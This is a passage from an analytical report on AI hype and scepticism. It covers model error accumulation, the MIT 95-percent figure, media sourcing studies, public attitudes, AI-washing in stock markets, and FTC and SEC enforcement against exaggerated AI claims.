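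But a failure at eight disks need not mean that reasoning has broken down. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, ran about 200,000 prompts on eight repetitive tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi. They suggest that a model makes small errors in deciding which earlier parts of the text to attend to. These errors build up with the length of the task, and the answer goes wrong when their total passes a threshold. In the simplest case of their formula, the chance of completing a task of length *c* without a mistake is

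1 − exp(−1/(*r* × *c*²))

where *r* measures how noisy the model is. If *r* is 0.0001, the model succeeds 98 percent of the time at length 50, 63 percent at 100, 22 percent at 200 and 6 percent at 400. On a graph this looks like a collapse, although the model is working in the same way throughout. The full formula fitted most of the results well but failed completely on one task. Raju and Netrapalli disclose that Netrapalli works at Google DeepMind, which made two of the three models they tested.

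If the trouble is accumulated error, engineers can correct mistakes along the way. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes more than a million moves. The system split the job into single moves and had copies of a model vote on each one. Suppose a model gets one move in 1,000 wrong. Working alone, it has a 36 percent chance of completing the ten-disk puzzle and practically none of completing the 20-disk one. If five copies vote and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong about once in 100 million moves, which gives the group a 99 percent chance of completing the 20-disk puzzle.

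Within five months, engineers had found a way to work around the "collapse". But sceptics are still right on the narrower point that a single model without checks can't be trusted with thousands of steps in a row.

### Ninety-five percent of companies

In July 2025, a group at MIT called NANDA reported that companies had put $30 billion to $40 billion into generative AI and that "95% of organizations are getting zero return". According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the group looked at more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences.

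The summary of MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025) says that 95 percent of organisations get no return. It also says that 5 percent of AI pilots earn millions while the rest have "no measurable P&L impact" (profit and loss), a claim quoted in Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025). A company can run several pilots, so the share of pilots that fail can differ from the share of companies that get no return. A pilot can also have an effect that doesn't show up in profit. If a tool saves 200 clerks 20 minutes a day and they go home on time, the company's profit doesn't change.

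The samples were also small for such a precise number. Five percent of 52 organisations is two or three. If three had succeeded, and the 52 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 16 percent. But the sample was not random, because it drew on people who attended the same few conferences.

Many people who quote the 95 percent figure leave out employees' own use of chatbots. Fortune (2025) reports the group's finding that staff at more than 90 percent of companies used personal chatbot accounts for work, while only 40 percent of companies had bought official subscriptions. The Law Gazette mentions a corporate lawyer who preferred a $20-a-month chatbot to the $50,000 contract-analysis tool her organisation had installed. The 95 percent figure describes official projects, so it is poor evidence that the models themselves are useless.

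Later evidence is indirect. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by usage, and many of them can leave at short notice, so it seems unlikely that nearly all of them were getting nothing. But most of that money comes from a fairly small number of heavy users, so the revenue doesn't show that the typical company's pilot succeeds. The NANDA group blamed tools that don't keep feedback or fit into a company's work, and paid little attention to the quality of the models. That explanation has held up better than the headline number, and it fits Demirer and colleagues' finding that AI tools add much more code than finished software.

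### Why negative results age faster

One correct proof is enough to show that a model can prove a theorem, and the proof stays correct whatever happens next. Saying that models can't prove it is a broader claim, because it also covers all other models, settings and further attempts. In November 2024, according to Time, the best models scored only 2 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and OpenAI announced a much better model one month later.

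Stump and colleagues showed how quickly this can happen even without a new generation of models. In spring 2026, 49 mathematicians wrote the study's 100 questions, each with a known answer.

| Date in 2026 | What the models were given | Solved by the best model | Still unsolved by every model so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May | Ten models, one attempt each | 44 | 41 |
| 22 May | Three models, 20 attempts each | 75 | 16 |
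| 2 June | Two models on heavier settings, three attempts each | 88 | 2 |
| 28 September | Seven newer models, some on two settings, one attempt each | 91 | 1 |

A critic who wrote on 13 May that AI could not solve 41 of the questions would have been wrong about 39 of them within three weeks. Much of that change came from repeated attempts. A model with a 5 percent chance of solving a question on each try has a 64 percent chance of solving it at least once in 20 tries. In September, four questions were solved by none of the newer models, which had one attempt each, but older models had already solved two of those four when they had 20 attempts.

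The questions were also likely to make models look bad at first, because the mathematicians kept only those that at most three of five leading models could answer. Mistakes in the answer key make models look worse still, because correct answers are marked wrong. Stump and colleagues removed three questions after a review by language models and the question writers, and later corrected four answers, three of them to the answer that GPT-5.5 Pro had given. Epoch AI found errors in 42 percent of the 350 FrontierMath problems it reviewed.

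A claim about how often a model succeeds is harder to refute than a claim that it can't succeed, because a single success refutes only the second. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 44 of the 100 questions at least once in 20 attempts, but only 15 percent of its attempts were correct. A critic who had said it was usually wrong on questions like these would still be right. Claims that depend on missing information, such as Narayanan and Kapoor's about predicting how children will turn out, are even harder to refute.

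Slow publication adds to the problem. At 12.5 index points a year, the best models gain about six points during the 180 days that Gringras and Salahshoor allow for a paper to appear. The delay affects papers that praise AI too, but reported failures are more likely to be out of date, because a reader can safely assume that something a model could do six months ago is still possible today.

### What sceptics gain

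The biography under Marcus's essay lists five books, including a *New York Times* bestseller. It also says that he founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016, and was executive chairman of Robust AI. In the essay, he wrote that he had spent his career lobbying for hybrid systems, so he stood to gain in reputation, and perhaps in business, if pure deep learning stalled. He described a long and bitter quarrel with Hinton, who he said once refused to answer his question and told him to go away. That quarrel could also have biased his criticism.

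Bender and Hanna sell a book, as do Narayanan and Kapoor, and well-known critics are invited to give talks. Critics who sell newsletters depend on renewals, just as companies that sell chatbot subscriptions do, and a reader who pays for scepticism may cancel if the writer comes to admire the technology. A book is even harder to revise than a newsletter, and *AI Snake Oil* still carried Narayanan's name when he said in July 2026 that he and his colleagues were not AI sceptics. He and Kapoor had risked losing readers who came for their newsletter's old title by renaming it, which is fairly good evidence that they were sincere.

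These sums are tiny beside OpenAI's marketing budget, but a person's bias depends on how much the money matters to them. A writer who earns most of their income from criticising AI has as strong a reason to keep criticising it as an engineer has to praise a company whose shares she owns.

Academics mostly compete for attention. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues note that the *Guardian* and the *Wall Street Journal* both covered the Apple paper, and each quick reply to it got some attention too. A sweeping conclusion about "AI" will probably interest more people than one about GPT-4o mini with its reasoning switched off. Gringras and Salahshoor leave open whether researchers write that way to get noticed, out of habit, or because they believe one model represents the rest.

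Some sceptical work also helps a rival product. Apple's own language models were weaker than the ones its researchers tested, so the company stood to gain if people believed that no model really reasoned. The best-known statistic against corporate AI came from NANDA (Networked Agents and Decentralized Architecture), a group that works on AI agents and wanted companies to use more advanced AI. The group benefits if companies conclude that ordinary chatbots fail because they don't learn from feedback.

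As with the companies' claims, a motive is a reason to check a claim but doesn't show that it is false. Lawsen thanks Claude Opus, a model made by Anthropic, for "doing the bulk of the writing" in his reply to Apple. Apple's researchers had tested an earlier Claude model, so a product of one of the criticised companies wrote much of the defence. Anyone can still check that six pairs cannot cross the river in a boat for three, and Apple's researchers removed those puzzles from their paper.

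## How claims reach the public and whether they change behaviour

An exaggerated claim, whether from a company or a sceptic, matters only if people hear it and act on it. A company's claim typically goes from a press release to a news story, then to people who might buy the product or the shares. Researchers have mostly studied these stages separately, so we know a fair amount about what newspapers print and much less about what readers do next.

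### From press release to news story

The best evidence that exaggeration passes from press releases into the news comes from medicine. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Petroc Sumner and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 British university press releases with the original papers and the resulting news stories. News stories gave bolder advice than the paper 58 percent of the time when the release had done so, and 17 percent of the time when it had not. The release may not always be the cause, since some findings may tempt both press officers and journalists to exaggerate.

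Researchers studying AI coverage have mostly counted who supplies the news. Oxford Martin School's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018) summarises eight months of reporting in six British outlets. Nearly 60 percent of the articles were about new industry products, announcements or initiatives, and a third relied on industry sources, mostly senior executives. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes the same research but gives 33 percent as industry's share of the sources, not of the articles. Academics made up about 17 percent of sources, according to Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, which is about half industry's share.

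Later studies also counted the voices in news coverage of AI. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) covered the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) covered quality and tabloid papers in four countries. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) covered only the *New York Times*.

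| Study | Articles | Who spoke |
|---|---|---|
| Vicsek and colleagues | 208, July 2021 to June 2022 | 75% of articles cited someone from a company, and 64% cited an expert from outside one |
| Zai and colleagues | 1,588, November 2020 to November 2022 | Journalists voiced 63% of the interpretations of AI, business people 13% and scientists 12% |
| Barakat | A sample from January to March 2024 | 67% of the people quoted worked in commercial technology |

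These percentages aren't comparable, because the researchers counted articles, interpretations and people respectively. If we leave out the journalists in Zai and colleagues' sample, business people voiced 36 percent of the remaining interpretations, the largest share, and scientists voiced 31 percent. None of the three studies recorded what prompted each article, so we can't tell from them whether companies still set the topic 60 percent of the time. The data in two of them also end before ChatGPT appeared.

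Experts who don't work for companies aren't always independent either. Vicsek and colleagues noticed that university researchers were often describing tools they were building, so they also sorted the articles by whether the people cited had a stake in the product. Of the 52 articles that cited only people with a stake, 71 percent focused mainly on benefits, compared with 46 percent of articles that also cited others and 12 percent of articles that cited nobody with a stake.

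A story's subject may determine both its sources and its tone, so quoting the seller may not be what makes the story favourable. A reporter covering a new product will naturally phone its maker, while one covering a biased hiring program will phone an activist. Felix Simon, a researcher quoted in Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, thinks journalists tend to take developers' claims at face value. Yet in about a fifth of the articles that cited only people with a stake, the reporters still emphasised the costs by adding criticism of their own. The share was 38 percent in the *New York Times* and 7 percent in the *Wall Street Journal*.

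### Whether the coverage is hype

Vicsek and colleagues found little hype in the three newspapers they studied. More articles complained that AI had fallen short of its promises than made grand predictions, which were usually a sentence or two from someone in the industry. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* likewise found newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil more critical than earlier work had assumed.

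*AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers 21,773 news articles, research press releases, videos and Reddit posts about language models in health, all from the two years after ChatGPT's launch. Their tone was generally positive and became more so. When people mentioned risks, they mostly meant wrong information, and they rarely explained that a language model generates its answers rather than looking them up. Posts on TikTok and Reddit were less likely than professional writing to mention risks.

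An article's subject probably explains much of the difference in tone. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used language models to judge the tone of 8,924 articles about AI from 2022 to 2024 and 4,000 articles that mentioned AI but were mainly about something else. In North America, articles about AI and healthcare, finance or computer chips were more positive, while those about politics, law and the media were more negative.

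About 33 percent of the North American articles on AI were negative, compared with 13 to 15 percent in China, India and the Middle East. But 41 percent of the North American comparison articles on other subjects were negative, so the coverage of AI was less negative than the coverage of those subjects. The other regions are not a neutral standard. For example, *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a study that found almost no discussion of AI's risks in Chinese state-aligned media.

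North American articles were also 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary message, but the gap shrank to 5 points once Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone. They take this as a sign that North American journalists are gloomy in general. But the adjustment may remove too much, since an article about somebody harmed by AI is negative partly because it carries a warning. The comparison with other subjects is better evidence for their view.

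Software can also miscount who is offering opinions about AI. In a comparison by Zai and colleagues, human coders attributed 3 percent of the interpretations to politicians, while a program attributed 33 percent of the voices to them because it counted anyone who was the subject of a sentence, whether or not they gave an opinion.

Publicity and sales do not always go together. Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* reports that OpenAI received 22 percent of company-level AI coverage in 500 outlets during 2025 and Anthropic received 4 percent. Anthropic nevertheless earned more than OpenAI in the spring and summer of 2026. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, which can test a coding agent without relying on press coverage. Coverage may matter more to OpenAI, which needs hundreds of millions of people to think of ChatGPT first.

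### What reading does to opinion

*Media hype or scepticism shapes AI's future as much as the technology* (2026), a Corvinus University of Budapest press release about Vicsek and colleagues' study of AI hype, exaggerates the study's findings. It claims that optimistic or pessimistic coverage strongly influences expectations about AI. The researchers coded newspaper articles but did not survey readers, so their results could not establish this.

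In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested how reading affects people's views of AI. They asked American adults for their views, gave them seven or eight pages of articles, and then asked again. They kept only the 815 people who answered at least seven of nine comprehension questions correctly. The topics included whether people might lose control of AI, whether it would replace human workers, and whether it was good for society.

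The researchers randomly assigned 718 of these people to read about either language models or recommendation systems, in wording that did or did not make the software sound human. Where one version said nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little or no difference to people's views.

Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI, including one that compared its power to that of nuclear weapons. Their views did shift substantially, and they began describing AI in more human terms themselves.

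These results count against the idea that a few humanlike verbs quickly inflate people's beliefs, and so bear on Placani's argument that such language is part of hype. They fit better with Vinsel's worry that warnings spread the companies' own picture of a powerful technology. However, people questioned straight after reading a frightening article may give the answer they think the researchers expect, and the study did not test whether the change lasted. Years of hearing that a program "thinks" might also have an effect that one sitting did not. People can also keep a $20 subscription after changing their minds about the future of humanity.

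### Who wants to use AI

People who know less about AI tend to be keener to use it, according to seven studies reported in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025). Most people expect the opposite. When the researchers asked 36 senior executives at a European insurance company whom they would target with AI products, all 36 chose better-informed customers.

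The researchers first compared an index of AI skills in 27 countries with a 2021 poll on whether people thought AI products were useful and trustworthy. Agreement was about 6 percentage points lower in a country with double the skills score, and just under 4 points lower after the researchers allowed for differences in human development. They then gave individuals a test of 17 or 25 questions about AI. Five of these studies of individuals measured the link directly, as the table shows. The table's last column comes from the researchers' test statistics.

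| Participants | What the researchers asked | Change per extra correct answer | Share of the variation in answers that knowledge accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | Would you use a chatbot for your assignments? (1 to 5) | −0.05 | 5% |
| 401 online workers | How often have you used AI tools in six months? (1 to 5) | −0.09 | 8% |
| 1,006 Americans, chosen to be representative | Would you prefer AI or a person for five tasks? (1 to 7) | −0.10 | 10% |
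| 1,000 online participants | Are AI products useful and trustworthy? (1 to 7) | −0.04 | 0.5% |
| 1,099 online workers | Would you prefer AI or a person for 26 tasks? (1 to 7) | −0.05 | 4% |

In the representative sample, two people whose scores on a 25-question test were ten correct answers apart would differ by about one point on the seven-point scale. That is a noticeable gap, but knowledge accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in any of these five studies, none of which recorded purchases.

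Tully and colleagues argue that people who know less about AI are keener to use it because it seems magical to them. Less knowledgeable people agreed more often that AI "seems like wizardry", and those who agreed were keener to use it. The less knowledgeable people also rated AI as less capable and feared it more, so they evidently weren't drawn to it by a belief that it is an infallible oracle. A company that exaggerates its model's accuracy may therefore not be appealing to what attracts them.

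The final study, with another 1,006 people, randomly varied the kind of task. For tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as humour, people who knew less about AI were again keener on it. For tasks that people associate as much with machines as with humans, such as calculation, people who knew more were keener. This would help explain why programmers and Anthropic's staff, who know a great deal about AI, use it so heavily.

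Survey-answering habits could also account for part of the link among individuals between knowing little about AI and being receptive to it. Someone who knows little about AI, or answers carelessly, may tick the middle of every scale. In the study of past use, the average answer was about 1.8 on a five-point scale, so a person who ticked 3 throughout would look like an unusually heavy user. The same habit could produce the reversal in the last study if better-informed people mostly chose a human for jokes and a machine for sums. However, Tully and colleagues screened out many careless participants, and this habit can't easily explain the differences between countries.

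Tully and colleagues advise companies to target less knowledgeable customers and warn that explaining AI may reduce its appeal, but they did not test the effect of teaching people about AI. Bergstrom and West cite the study right after writing that people who "buy into the illusion" are more receptive to language models. That claim goes further than the evidence, since the study measured people's knowledge and feelings of magic but not how much marketing they had seen.

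### What the word "AI" does to a product

Experiments suggest that mentioning AI in a product description often makes people less willing to buy the product, though AI's magical reputation might be expected to help sell it. *Adverse impacts of revealing the presence of "Artificial Intelligence (AI)" technology in product and service descriptions on purchase intentions* (Mesut Cicek, Dogan Gursoy and Lu Lu, 2024) reports experiments in which people read product descriptions that were identical except for the term "artificial intelligence". In one experiment, people who saw the term in a description of a smart television were less inclined to buy it. They also trusted the product less, and the effect was stronger for risky purchases such as medical devices and financial services.

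Because the researchers chose at random who saw the term, the wording caused the difference in people's answers. But the effect is on what people say they would buy, not necessarily on what they do buy. A shopper may also see no reason for a television to contain AI, or suspect that it will collect data, yet happily use a chatbot whose purpose is obvious.

Cicek and colleagues' results are compatible with Tully and colleagues'. Cicek and colleagues compared average responses to two descriptions, while Tully and colleagues compared people with each other, so the label could put off most buyers while attracting a minority who find it magical.

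Surveys also show that many people use AI without trusting it much. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie et al., 2025) reports on a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG. About 66 percent used AI regularly but only 46 percent were willing to trust it, so at least 20 percent used it regularly without being willing to trust it. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reported that 50 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, while 10 percent were more excited than concerned.

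Rising use is poor evidence that the public believes the advertising. People may use a chatbot because it is free, because their employer expects it, or because it is good enough for a task where mistakes don't matter.

### Whether talk of AI raises share prices

Economists measure investors' reactions with event studies. They estimate how much a share's price would have changed without the news and subtract that from the actual change. Suppose a company's shares usually move 1.5 times as much as the market. If the market rises 2 percent on the day the company announces an AI project, its shares should rise about 3 percent anyway. If they rise 6 percent, the "abnormal return" is about 3 percent.

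In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001) studied 95 companies that adopted internet-style names during the dot-com boom, in 1998 and 1999. Over the ten days around when the name change was announced, their shares rose about 74 percent more than expected. Companies that did little business on the internet gained about as much as the others, so investors were probably not responding to better prospects.

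Wen and Guo (2026) summarise research on companies' AI claims in *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning*. A 2025 study by Li found short-term abnormal gains after companies packed their disclosures with AI terms. Li also found that in about 10.8 percent of American company-quarters, talk of AI far exceeded investment in it. Anand and colleagues found that inflated claims were concentrated just before companies issued new shares.

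This timing suggests that managers exaggerate when they stand to benefit most, as one would expect if investors reward growth stories. It doesn't prove this, because a company about to spend heavily on AI has an honest reason to talk about it and to raise money. A short-term gain could also mean either that investors are falling for a buzzword or that they are learning about a real project.

Wen and Guo built a program to detect AI washing among 4,892 Chinese listed companies, but parts of their case are weak. They report that the number of listed companies mentioning AI in quarterly earnings communications grew by more than 380 percent between 2022 and 2025, and conclude that some of this must be inflated because real deployment can't have grown so fast. But ChatGPT appeared during that period, and companies can start using a chatbot quickly.

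The researchers flagged companies as suspicious if they were in the top 25% of their industry for talk about AI and the bottom 25% for investment in it. At most 25% of the 88,412 company-quarters, or 22,103, could meet both conditions, and the researchers flagged 21,847. Something is wrong with the rule or the count unless the companies that talk most about AI are almost exactly the ones that invest least.

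There is less evidence that companies are punished later for exaggerating than that they are rewarded early. Wen and Guo matched their data with Chinese regulators' records and found confirmed violations in 1,247 company-quarters, or 1.4 percent. They cite estimates that AI washing affects 12 to 15 percent of company-quarters in China. If both figures are roughly right, regulators have caught about one case in ten, and a fine would have to be about ten times the gain to make exaggeration unprofitable on average. Neither figure measures whether investors sell the shares once the truth comes out, which would punish the company even without a regulator.

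The evidence on products and shares suggests that the word "AI" may put customers off buying a television while making the manufacturer's shares more attractive to investors. A manager who believed both findings would mention AI often to investors but rarely on packaging.

### The fall in AI shares

In the autumn of 2026, investors sold shares in many AI companies. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5 percent on 5 November, to about 12 percent below its October record. *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reported that an index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

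Reuters (2026), in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, attributed the November fall in tech stocks to several worries. Investors doubted that spending on AI would pay off, but they were also worried about financing and about whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres. People who think AI is a bubble can point to the fall as the moment when investors stopped believing the hype, but that explanation leaves out the other worries.

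A change in financing alone can move share prices a long way. If a company will earn $100 ten years from now, an investor who wants a return of 10 percent a year will pay $38.55 for that profit today, while one who wants 13 percent will pay $29.46. The second price is 24 percent lower, although both investors expect the same profit. Shares in AI companies are especially sensitive to this because most of their expected profits are far in the future.

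The fall also did not follow bad news about what the models could do, since Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis that same November. Anthropic still completed its record share offering two weeks after the Nasdaq's drop. Share prices reflect guesses about future profits, and a brilliant model can still lose money if rivals sell something similar for less. The fall is therefore evidence that investors had paid too much, or had come to think so, but neither it nor the earlier rise is good evidence of whether a chatbot's answers deserve trust.

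### The experiment companies could publish

None of these studies followed a claim from announcement to purchase. Content analysts know what journalists wrote but not who read it, and Tully and colleagues know who likes AI but not which advertisements they saw. A company can test the link between claims and purchases by showing a bold claim to some randomly chosen customers and a modest one to others, then counting how many in each group subscribe and how many are still paying six months later. Online advertisers routinely run such tests, and OpenAI, with its huge marketing budget, has the means and a strong reason to find out which claims work. Published results would show whether overselling wins customers who stay, which newspaper archives and opinion surveys can't show.

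## When an exaggerated AI claim breaks the law

A company that exaggerates what its model can do may be breaking the law. In the United States the main rule for consumers is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it and treats a claim as deceptive if it would probably mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the seller meant to deceive anyone, so sellers can't defend themselves by showing that they believed in their product, as medicine sellers could in 1912.

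### Praise, facts and forecasts

"Our most powerful model yet" is puffery, meaning praise too vague for a reasonable buyer to rely on. "Powerful" has no unit of measurement, so a judge couldn't say how much better the new model had to be. The phrase does contain a small checkable claim, since it would be false if the new model did worse than the old one at everything.

Context can turn vague praise into a factual claim. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery by itself but became a misleading factual claim once the company ran it with advertisements comparing its sauce and dough with Pizza Hut's. Papa John's still won, because Pizza Hut had not shown that the claim affected what people bought. By the same reasoning, "our most powerful model yet" above a chart of test scores is partly a claim about the scores.

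A seller who advertises that a tool "detects AI text with 98% accuracy" is making a factual claim and needs evidence for it beforehand. Workado advertised almost exactly this, but the FTC alleged that independent testing found its detector 53 percent accurate on general-purpose text. Workado had also said the tool was trained on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. According to the FTC, the model had been trained or tuned only for academic writing.

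The difference matters to users. Suppose an editor checks 1,000 articles, 100 of them written by AI, and the detector is equally accurate on both kinds. At 98 percent accuracy, it flags 98 AI articles and 18 human ones, so 84 percent of the flagged articles are AI-written. At 53 percent accuracy, it flags 53 AI articles and 423 human ones, so only 11 percent of the flagged articles are AI-written.

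In its public analysis of the Workado settlement, the FTC (2025) described the accuracy claim as false, misleading or "not substantiated at the time the representation was made". A seller who guesses a number can therefore break the law even if the number is right. The rule also applies to a salesman who never asked for the failure rate and so isn't lying.

"Superintelligence by 2030" is a forecast, which can't be false when someone makes it. It can still be unlawful if the speaker doesn't believe it or hides facts that undermine it, but both are hard to prove. The law treats forecasts about a customer's income much more strictly. A seller who promises $10,000 a month implies that earlier customers earned something like that, and the FTC can check what they earned.

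### Operation AI Comply

In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply.

| Company | What it advertised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | "The world's first robot lawyer" | It paid $193,000 and had to warn past subscribers |
| Ascend Ecom | AI tools that would earn customers thousands of dollars a month from online shops | $25 million judgment, partly suspended, and a ban on selling business opportunities |
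| Ecommerce Empire Builders | An "AI-powered Ecommerce Empire" | $9.8 million judgment, partly suspended, and the same ban |
| FBA Machine | Guaranteed income from online shops that used AI software | $15.7 million judgment, partly suspended, and the same ban |
| Rytr | A writing assistant that could produce customer reviews | A ban on selling review generators, which the FTC later withdrew |

Only the DoNotPay case was about exaggerating how well a chatbot does its job. DoNotPay promised "perfectly valid legal documents in no time", but according to the FTC it had neither tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer nor hired lawyers to check its work. The agency could therefore act without checking how many of the documents were bad.

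In the three shop cases, the sellers mostly added AI claims to an old kind of scheme. Customers paid tens of thousands of dollars for an online shop that was supposed to run itself, but the income rarely came. These promises would have been illegal even without any mention of AI. In a settlement with the FTC (2025), the owner of Ecommerce Empire Builders gave up rental properties and luxury watches to help pay refunds. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit lists several similar schemes in *FTC Shuts Down AI-Driven Business Opportunity Scheme*, including one that advertised an "AI supercomputer".

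Rytr's software did what the company said it did. The FTC objected that it produced detailed reviews full of facts the user had never supplied, so anyone who published one would almost certainly be deceiving readers. Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voted against the case. President Trump's AI Action Plan later told the agency to review its old orders and seek to drop any that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December 2025 the FTC, now with Ferguson as chairman, withdrew the ban it had imposed in the Rytr case.

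In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commissioners reasoned that a supplier can be liable for someone else's deception if it hands over misleading sales material, if its product is inherently deceptive, or if it knows or should know that the customer will use the product to break the law. They found that the complaint against Rytr showed none of these and did not allege that anyone had published a false review. Ferguson had argued in his dissent that the original theory would also condemn the makers of pencils and typewriters. That comparison is a little too generous to Rytr, whose software had a setting for testimonials. But an honest customer could use the software to draft a real review, as the FTC acknowledged in the complaint.

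The withdrawal doesn't make it any safer to exaggerate, because Rytr was never accused of exaggerating. In the same order, the FTC cites the DoNotPay case with approval and promises more cases against companies that deceive people about what their AI can do. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, counted three such cases between April 2025 and early 2026.

One of the three cases, against Workado, ended without any payment. The company had to stop making claims it couldn't support, keep its evidence and email its customers about the settlement. Each violation of a final order like this can bring a penalty of up to $53,088, so Workado risks much more if it makes unsupported claims again. In another case, the FTC accused Air AI of misleading small businesses about earnings and refunds. The settlement includes an $18 million judgment, but the company and its operators couldn't pay it, and the operators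 owe only $50,000, less than 0.3 percent.

Nobody has settled how much evidence a performance claim needs. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), expects the standard to require information about how the developer trained and tested the model. That standard would be harder to meet for a general chatbot than for an AI detector, because a detector does one task and a chatbot's accuracy depends on what people ask it.

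### The microphones that weren't listening

Cox Media Group, an American media company, sold small businesses a service called "Active Listening" from 2023 to mid-2024. Its salespeople said that AI picked up conversations near people's phones, televisions and smart speakers, then showed ads to local people who had talked about buying something. According to the FTC, the service used no voice data. Cox and two smaller firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup, and the lists didn't match the areas the customers had paid for.

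The firms also claimed that consumers had agreed to this by accepting the terms of service of various apps. The FTC rejected that argument and added that the service, which small businesses had paid for, would have been illegal if it had worked.

The FTC announced final orders on 27 August 2026. Cox pays $880,000 and the other two firms pay $25,000 each, and the FTC can use the money to compensate customers. None of the firms admitted the allegations. PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026) explains that the orders last 20 years and that, for five years after last making an advertising claim, the firms must keep any test or study that casts doubt on it.

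MindSift and 1010 Digital Works also faced a charge of giving Cox the means to deceive its customers. The same legal theory had failed against Rytr, but it fit this case because the two firms had provided the misleading sales pitches themselves.

### Claims made to investors

Investors have separate protections, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces most of them. The law firm Orrick noted in *FTC Targets Unfair or Deceptive AI Practices With Five New Enforcement Actions* (2024) that the SEC and the Justice Department had also begun pursuing companies that lied to investors about their use of AI.

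The SEC announced its first two "AI washing" settlements in March 2024, with the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a combined $400,000. Delphia had said that it used its clients' data to make its AI better at picking investments, but it had no such system. Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. In January 2025 the SEC settled, without a fine, with Presto Automation, which had overstated how far its voice system for drive-through restaurants removed the need for human order-takers.

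Criminal prosecutors have concentrated on founders of start-ups. In June 2024 they charged Ilit Raz, whose recruitment company, Joonko, had raised at least $21 million. They alleged that she raised it partly by inventing customers. In April 2025 they charged Albert Saniger, who had raised more than $40 million for Nate, a shopping app that was supposed to use AI to complete purchases on any website. According to the prosecutors, the app completed effectively none of the purchases automatically, and workers in the Philippines were doing them by hand.

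Shareholders also sue over exaggerated AI claims. The consulting firm Cornerstone Research counted seven AI-related class actions by American shareholders in 2023 and 15 in 2024. In June 2025, Apple's shareholders filed one accusing the company of overstating how soon it could deliver a more capable version of its assistant Siri. Ordinarily, shareholders in these suits have to show that executives knew a statement was false or were reckless about whether it was true.

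A company takes a greater legal risk when it exaggerates in a prospectus. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy newly offered shares can sue if the filing contained an important false statement or omitted a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove intent, and the company can't defend itself by showing that it was careful, although its directors and banks can.

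Suppose Anthropic's shares, offered at $83, fall to $60 after investors learn that a figure in the prospectus was wrong. Someone who bought at $83 can claim up to $23 a share. Someone who paid $111.50 on the first day of trading has lost $51.50 but can also claim only $23, because the law ignores anything paid above the offer price. The company can reduce the damages by proving that something else caused part of the fall. Buyers must also trace their shares to the offering, which may be difficult if staff were selling other shares at the same time. Damages for the whole offering are capped at the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised.

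In a 2015 case about the drug-services company Omnicare, the Supreme Court ruled that an honest opinion in a prospectus isn't a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong. The opinion can still be misleading if the company left out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would want to know. A 1995 law also protects listed companies' forecasts if they come with meaningful warnings, but it excludes initial public offerings.

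The legal risk of a forecast therefore depends on where it appears. A chief executive who predicts "superintelligence by 2030" in an essay for the general public runs almost no legal risk. A listed company can make the same forecast on a call with investors if it adds proper warnings. Investors could sue over the forecast in a prospectus for a first share offering if the company's own researchers had told management that 2030 was out of the question and the filing didn't mention it.

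### Action against the large developers

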